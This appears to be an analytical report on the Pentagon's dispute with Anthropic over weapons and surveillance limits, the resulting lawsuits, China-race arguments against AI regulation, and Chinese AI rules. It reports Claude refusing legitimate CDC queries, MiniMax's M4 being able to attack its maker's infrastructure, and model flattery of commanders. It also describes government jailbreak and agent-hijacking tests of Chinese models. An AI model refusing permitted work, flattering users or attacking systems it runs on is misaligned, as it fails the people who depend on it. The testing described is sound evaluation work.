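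Competition with China is much less relevant to the limit on surveillance. China's surveillance of its own citizens gives its army no advantage that the Pentagon could offset by watching Americans. Chinese spies do work inside the United States, but looking for them doesn't normally require watching everyone, and Anthropic's terms already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence.

The Pentagon's other reasons would hold even if the United States had no rivals. In NSPM-11, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Any large customer would worry about this, and the Pentagon's later trouble in removing Claude suggests the worry was justified. But banning a supplier leaves the Pentagon with fewer. It could have fixed its dependence on Anthropic by adding other suppliers, without changing either limit.

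Hegseth's main complaint was that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael says Anthropic demanded that officers phone it for permission during an attack, which would give it a veto. Anthropic denies making that demand. The ability to switch Claude off remotely would also give the company a veto, but the government did not dispute in court that Anthropic lacks this ability. A contract term is less like a veto, since the Pentagon can read it in advance, plan around it and buy something else.

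Even so, a fixed contract term can cause a dispute at a bad time. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a permitted use of Claude during active military operations. The complaint concerned a comment that an unnamed executive had made to a software vendor. The court record does not establish what the executive was worried about, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The incident was small, but it helps explain why a commander would prefer a contract with fewer terms to interpret, although someone would still have to interpret "lawful".

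Anthropic's reasons do not depend on having a rival either. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. An enemy's drones do not make Claude better at telling soldiers from civilians. But they can make a commander willing to risk more mistakes, a tradeoff Hegseth endorsed in his remark about imperfect alignment. Anthropic's argument could also stop applying as the technology improves, because Amodei was writing in February about what "today's technology" could do.

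A harder question for Anthropic is why the Pentagon's own tests would not be enough. The military tests each new Claude model before using it, and Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. If the tests are good, an unreliable weapon will fail them and Anthropic's limit is redundant. The limit is useful mainly if officials rush or waive the tests, which is a reasonable fear because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can grant waivers.

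Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can, for example, buy some location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The labour needed to go through such data used to protect most people. Spending five minutes on each of 340 million Americans would occupy about 14,000 analysts for a year. A model could do the same work far more cheaply without any change in the law, so a contract for "all lawful uses" might permit the surveillance Anthropic feared even if every official obeyed the rules.

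### What the other suppliers accepted

In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing. Each company agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The government heavily redacted many of the documents. By September the only contract for classified networks it had released was OpenAI's, so a clause-by-clause comparison is impossible.

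The known terms suggest that xAI, OpenAI and Google all accepted lawful use as the standard. xAI reportedly did so for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Trump's order. Its published language allows all lawful purposes, but says the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added a sentence against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Google's classified agreement, as The Information described it in April, allows any lawful government purpose. It reportedly discourages mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

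In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the two companies' terms do differ. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends partly on Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. If a new version required less human control, OpenAI's limit would loosen with it, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. This is an advantage for the Pentagon, because the government keeps the power to decide how much human control is required.

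The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a system that would rarely refuse requests. That request concerns refusals trained into the model, which a lawful-use clause does not remove. Whether fewer refusals are an improvement depends on which requests the model stops refusing. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, whose staff have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission and expertise while keeping its limits on weapons and surveillance.

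### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

Trump issued NSPM-11 on 5 June, while the lawsuits were under way. It does not name Anthropic, but its rule against suppliers being able to block or alter military systems closely resembles Michael's complaints. The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, including companies that work only as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for example to meet an operational need, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's senior advisers.

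It is unclear whether a use limit like Anthropic's would break these rules. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", and a contract clause gives a company no technical ability to stop a use. The wording more plausibly covers a trained refusal, because a model that refuses a lawful order does prevent a use. Companies that want to keep their contracts will probably read the rules broadly.

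The White House kept several safeguards in its memorandum. It required testing and gave the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to propose standard test methods. Agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders remain responsible for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, dismissed the promises about rights as "lip service". That is too harsh on the testing rules, which come with deadlines and named officials. It is fairer about surveillance, where the memorandum mostly tells agencies to obey laws that already bound them and does not address Anthropic's worry that those laws allow too much.

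Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance, which barred agencies from certain uses of AI. He ordered new guidance and a classified annex, so outsiders may not be able to tell which prohibitions remain.

NSPM-11 cites competitors' disregard for human oversight and civil liberties as a reason to adopt AI faster while "maintaining rigorous oversight". It does not tell agencies to disregard those protections too. On paper, at least, the president accepted the adversary argument for moving faster but not for copying rivals.

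### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws that allow the Pentagon to exclude risky suppliers. The older law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, secretly add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. To use it, the government had to treat an American company as the adversary.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case under that law in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted this. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services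 as essential, Michael had said a deal was close, and officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding and fixing security flaws.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under the newer law, was more deferential and in April refused to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

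| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic the kind of risk the law covers? | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, with "ample support" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
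| Did Anthropic get proper notice? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under this law | Left the designation under the 2018 law in force |

The appeals court majority gave weight to evidence that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). That evidence concerns trained refusals, while the contract dispute was about use limits. The only such refusal that Lin discussed, the CDC case, involved the commercial version of Claude rather than the one built for national security users. Still, a military that relies on a model has good reason to care about unexpected refusals, whatever causes them.

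Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, disagreed with the majority about what the law counts as a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, made a similar criticism, arguing that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported Anthropic, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had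 reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Neither court ruled on whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Lin did not have to decide whether Claude could choose targets reliably or whether surveillance law is out of date, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority left it to "the President and the Secretary of War" to balance the risks.

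### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that officials said in September they were close to moving all classified work off Claude and had begun to deploy models adapted for the military.

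The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* for the South Korean outlet iNews24, the Pentagon had planned to finish removing them by the end of August, but Claude was part of too many systems. One of them was Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

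The removal took just over seven months from Hegseth's announcement. Lin's ruling describes no mission that either of Anthropic's limits had stopped. On the public evidence, removing Anthropic caused the Pentagon more trouble than the limits had, although some blocked mission may be classified and the limits might have caused problems later. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of how well the replacements do the same work.

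### Who should set the limits

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He has a point, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A company with a much better model than anyone else's could also gain a lot of influence over defence policy by deciding what to sell.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claimed only that a company can decide what it is willing to supply. The two positions are compatible as long as the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. If only one company could build an essential system, the case for compelling it to help would be much stronger. Hegseth weakened that case when he said he had many other suppliers.

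Biddle writes that the contract records show how far the Pentagon expects AI companies to influence how it uses their technology. This also makes it harder to argue that a vendor should just deliver the product. Engineers who help build a targeting system are likely to know of faults in it that officers do not, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously even if the government makes the final decision.

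It also matters whether the Pentagon or Congress sets the limits. Hegseth wrote the "any lawful use" policy, and the Pentagon can revise its own directive on autonomous weapons, but only Congress can write a statute. In their brief, the former officials complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have the capability for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use that capability lawfully. Congress could require that explanation. It could also write either of Anthropic's limits into law. A contract for any lawful use would then include that limit, and no supplier would have to insist on it.

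## Competition with China as a reason for lighter AI rules

A rule on autonomous weapons might slow a soldier by seconds in a fight with an enemy who is already attacking. A law on AI developers costs them money and perhaps slows them by months, but it would lead to national defeat only if it delayed American models, the delay let Chinese models overtake them, and the Chinese government gained something important from being ahead. Politicians who cite China as a reason for lighter regulation often leave out the intermediate steps.

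### The moratorium on state AI laws

Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces. That second warning could justify more regulation, since one way to prevent theft is to require AI companies to guard their models better.

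In May, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". According to Abiri, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also said she wanted to beat China, so the parties disagreed more about how to regulate AI than about whether to compete.

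Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after a compromise on a shorter one failed.

Supporters also complained that companies would face a patchwork of 50 state laws. This complaint doesn't depend on competition with China. Its natural remedy is a single national law, which could be as strict as any state's, but the moratorium included no national law to replace the state laws it suspended.

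The White House took the same position in its AI Action Plan that July. The plan's first line describes a race for global dominance, and the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Further attempts to override those laws followed, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces most of them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft bill of June 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft would have required audits of four leading developers.

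| Date | Step | Treatment of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A Justice Department task force challenges them in court; states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Congress should set a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development, with federal audits twice a year |
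| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline of the FRONTIER Act | Weaker laws give way; more protective ones stand |

None of these is a statute. The bills differ somewhat from the 2025 moratorium because they would replace state rules with federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January. The pressure may still have affected Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against the law, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and in May the state replaced the law with a milder one before any court had ruled.

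### Lobbyists and believers

Technology companies have paid for much of the campaign. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. The website carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

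OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. The company cited China as a reason for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. Because the same reason supports all of these requests, it gives officials little help in choosing among them.

Some of the people making the argument clearly believe it, as Transformer acknowledges. One way to tell who does might be to check whether they also support measures against China that would cost American companies money, such as limits on chip exports. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation because of the race but favoured selling China more chips. He explains the apparent inconsistency by arguing that China would otherwise learn to make its own.

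Anthropic's Amodei passes the test, since he wants tighter export controls. But his company does not sell chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Transformer's own main funder has close links with Anthropic and paid for think tanks that helped shape those controls. Almost everyone in this debate has beliefs that suit their interests, so motives are little help in judging whether a rule would slow anyone down.

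### Europeans cite America, and Chinese officials do too

European governments make a similar argument, but their main rival is often the United States, an ally. During negotiations on the European Union's AI Act in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the large models behind chatbots, partly to protect European start-ups. In April 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI, and was also looking for ways to lighten the Act's burden on small companies. British ministers delayed an AI bill for fear of scaring off investment. In these cases officials feared losing an industry, which is a legitimate worry but doesn't justify the risks a country might accept to avoid losing a war.

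Chinese President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. Chinese regulators had already softened their draft rules on generative AI in July 2023 by dropping a blanket licensing requirement, though they kept security assessments and political controls on content. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because officials deliberate in private.

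American talk of an AI race is also heard in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the doctrine behind all this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its adherents hold that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove, so governments should win first and regulate later. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind it:

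1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

He rejects all three. He rejects the first because rivals catch up within months. The second, which he confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption, is the easiest to test, but his evidence against it is mixed.

Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which some companies try out new products under supervision. Those companies got authorised 40 per cent faster than usual and, after successful tests, attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the 40 per cent figure compares two regulated routes to market, so it doesn't show how either compares with having no regulator. The higher investment may partly reflect which companies the regulator chose to admit.

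Abiri also uses drug approval as an example. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and set deadlines for its work. This shows that a well-funded regulator can be much faster than a poorly funded one. Still, an AI developer that had to wait ten months would probably see a competitor release a better model in the meantime.

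Abiri's own account of China contains the best evidence that regulation slows AI companies down. Baidu's chatbot Ernie waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment. Abiri cites the delay to show that Chinese companies are regulated too, but it also shows that review before release can hold up a leading product. Most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks, once officials had standardised the paperwork. Together with American banking reform, whose cost Abiri puts at over $50 billion a year, these cases support his more modest claim that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one. They also show that rules can cause delay and expense.

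### Is the cost 1 or 2 per cent?

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the safety laws American legislators were considering would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. He was referring mainly to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As he describes them, they require the biggest developers to disclose their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties and tell the government if it could.

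He started from the budgets of two non-profits that already test models for such dangers, about $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He allowed $25 million for a large company, which would pay higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would be at most 0.1 per cent of the total. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for rules that safety campaigners might want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

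Alexander credits the United States with ten times China's computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. If training costs rise by 2 per cent, the ratio falls to about 9.8. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the cost increase shortens the lead by about 0.9 per cent (log₁₀ 1.02), or three to six days.

The percentage depends heavily on the training budget. For a company that spent $500 million on training, $25 million of tests would cost 5 per cent of its training budget, before allowing for delay. That is a good reason to apply such laws only to the largest developers.

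Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, agreed with most of Alexander's points but rejected his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, he argued that nobody can neatly separate safety work from the rest of a company. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in its legal department, yet he thinks they slow the business by far more than that. He also argued that compliance may put off talented young researchers, and that rules tend to accumulate once an agency exists to enforce them.

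Krishnan does not measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he grants that they may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. Alexander's tenfold adjustment was meant to cover delay, but it came from informal conversations. A percentage of cost is also a poor way to express delay, because a company that waits 30 days for approval loses 30 days whatever its budget. If its lead shrinks by the same amount, the loss is five to ten times as large as Alexander's 2 per cent.

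Alexander exempts one kind of law from his estimate. Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. He thinks laws like this could slow the adoption of AI across the economy, which is China's strongest area, and that a lead in computing power might not make up for the delay. Such laws are the best case for the China argument in civilian regulation, but the FRONTIER Act does little about them. The bill would override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which Alexander considers cheap, and would leave states free to regulate the organisations that use AI.

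Alexander also compares safety laws with chip exports. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Even if safety rules cost ten times what he thinks, they would only cut a tenfold advantage to about 8.3 times, so anyone who opposes the rules because of China should care much more about chip exports.

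Company records could settle most of the dispute over delay. For each major release, a developer knows when training finished, when each safety test began and ended, and what else held up the launch. If engineers were still working on the product when the testers finished, the tests didn't delay the release. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so researchers with access to these dates could compare the same companies before and after, leaving out any testing they already did voluntarily. No such comparison appears to be public. Researchers could also study whether businesses in states with laws like Colorado's original one adopted AI more slowly than similar businesses elsewhere.

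### Company policies that depend on competitors

AI companies have also allowed for competition in their own safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. Under the new version, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

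That last promise keeps OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a competitor's level but still allows a large drop, since a company can be more protective than a reckless competitor without being very protective. The clause makes most sense for dangers that a competitor's model already poses. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to provide them. The reasoning doesn't work for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger.

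Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Its executives wrote then that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not rule out weapons. The old pledge would have been hard to reconcile with the classified contract that Google reportedly signed with the Pentagon in 2026.

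Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the version published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It said it would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, and it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. This change was separate from its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

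Google's executives had hostile states in mind, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies cover any competitor, and most of their closest competitors are American. Congress could require OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to keep the same safeguards, and none would fall behind the others by complying. Premise 4 of the adversary argument, that the constraint cannot be made reciprocal, therefore fails for domestic competitors. It may well hold for Chinese ones, since Congress cannot legislate for them. If an American company says that competition with other American companies keeps it from being more careful, that is a reason for regulation.

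### Washington starts to review models before release

By the spring of 2026, officials were so worried about AI models that could find security flaws that the White House drafted an order on reviewing new models before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example of the models that worried them. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. He explained that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

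Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly lobbied against the order overnight. Some of Nextgov's sources gave a more mundane explanation, that several of the invited chief executives could not come.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main difference was that developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, rather than up to 90, before sharing it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still opens by crediting American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly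 burdensome regulation". It then tells agencies to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting in August agreed to the resulting framework, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, said the framework covered only closed models, which developers do not release for others to download and run. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open, so leaving out open models may spare the American companies that compete with them, but it also means the framework would not cover an open model that turned out to be good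 at hacking.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in mid-October, when the framework was still secret. That may overstate it, since a company can legally decline, though one that wants government contracts may not feel free to.

The review would slow American developers less if they keep working while they wait. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to hand over models close to their public release, and engineers can train the next model while the government tests the finished one. A 30-day review would then delay customers' access by up to a month but delay research much less.

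## Whether rivals really operate without constraints

The White House claimed in NSPM-11 that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but it named no country, weapon or incident. Presidents seldom publish evidence in such memoranda, and American intelligence agencies may have secret evidence. Still, the claim is the official version of premise 1, that the rival lacks the constraint, and people outside government can judge it only on public evidence.

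"Unconstrained" can mean three things. A rival may have published no rule, which is easy to check but is weak evidence that it has none, since armies can keep their rules secret. It may have a rule that its soldiers or companies ignore, which outsiders can discover only by watching how those soldiers or companies act. Or it may have different constraints, as when a government makes chatbots refuse to discuss its leaders but doesn't check whether they help with hacking.

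A rival's speed depends on the constraints it follows, which may differ from the ones it publishes. If the Chinese army published a rule requiring an operator to approve every strike but its units ignored it, American drones would face a faster enemy, which they would not if the army followed such a rule in secret. Constraints that differ from American ones can also slow a rival just as much. Testing whether a chatbot criticises the Communist Party for a month delays a Chinese developer as long as a month of testing for help with biological weapons delays an American one.

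### China's rules for civilian AI

China regulates public chatbots more heavily than the US federal government does. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services.

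A national standard, which began as technical guidance in February 2024, sets out how to test a model and lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates core socialist values, such as subversion, terrorism and obscenity. The other groups include discrimination, stolen trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Biological weapons appear only in a general warning about long-term dangers.

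Under the standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of 500 or more questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about Chinese history and politics. China therefore sets a numerical limit on false refusals, which no American law appears to do.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and add hidden labels to the files' metadata. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI, but it consists mostly of promises to support research, improve ethical rules and monitor risks more closely.

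Many of these rules protect the party's political control rather than anyone's safety, though labels do help people recognise fakes. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) also describes a 2024 safety framework, expanded in 2025, that warns about AI systems escaping human control. The framework is guidance rather than law, but officials are now turning its principles into rules for AI agents that would leave decisions with the user.

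Chinese companies publish little about their safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading developers between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine had results published by launch day. The companies may have tested other models privately, and Chinese law requires tests for many public services, so these figures are stronger evidence that the companies disclose little than that they test little.

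Some Chinese AI companies have recently become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model after finding that M4 could attack the company's own infrastructure. A state newspaper has an interest in reporting this, but a company gives something up when it withholds a capability.

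So premise 1 is false if C is regulation of AI developers in general, but it may be true if C is a particular American rule, such as a duty to publish safety policies. The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public, which would include an army using it internally.

### What Chinese models refuse

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models were much easier to trick into following an attacker's instructions hidden in, say, an email.

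Newer results are more mixed. In June 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable model anyone could then download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks they tried worked either.

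GLM-5.2 refused much less often when the requests did not sound malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself, while the American models had their companies' extra filters switched on. Z.ai may have filters on its website that CAISI didn't test. The comparison is still fair for assessing misuse, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 without any filters and strip out its refusals.

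Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, followed in July. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, so the test doesn't show which country's models refuse more.

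Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, is an example of a rival model with different constraints. CAISI found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot evidently worked to restrict the model, but mainly for a Chinese audience and on topics that matter to Chinese censors.

The evidence on hacking and biology gives some support to premise 1 as it applies to trained refusals, but it provides little information about the Chinese military. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese models with an annex about Zhipu and the cyber force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. But soldiers don't have to use the public version of a Chinese model, since engineers can retrain it to refuse more or less.

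### What the PLA publishes about human control

China has published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09. The best public guide to the PLA's official position is probably its newspaper, PLA Daily, which the Central Military Commission controls. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for phrases about AI and command. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share with this message grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

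These articles usually argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war, but they also raise practical objections. One warned in June 2026 that AI models tend to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong, and called this a "severe threat" to command decisions, the South China Morning Post reported.

Humans can command a war and still use autonomous weapons. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) describes a PLA Daily article that favoured a model in which people plan and AI executes. A commander could follow that model by choosing an area and a time, then sending drones to find their own targets there. The Pentagon's directive permits something similar after review.

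Lim stresses that the articles show what the PLA is willing to commit itself to in print, not what officers believe. They are weak evidence of practice because an army without a strict rule might publish them too. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the PLA would print such articles if it kept operators in control of its weapons, and a 70 per cent chance if it didn't. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should become only 56 per cent confident that it did (0.9 ÷ 1.6).

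Chinese officials make the same accusation against the United States. In March 2026, responding to reports that the US military was using AI without restrictions, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against leaving life-and-death judgements to algorithms, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026). A Chinese analyst who had read only Hegseth's January memo might well agree with Jiang, without learning that Directive 3000.09 was still in force. American analysts could make a similar mistake about China, whose rules are harder to find.

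### China's positions at the UN

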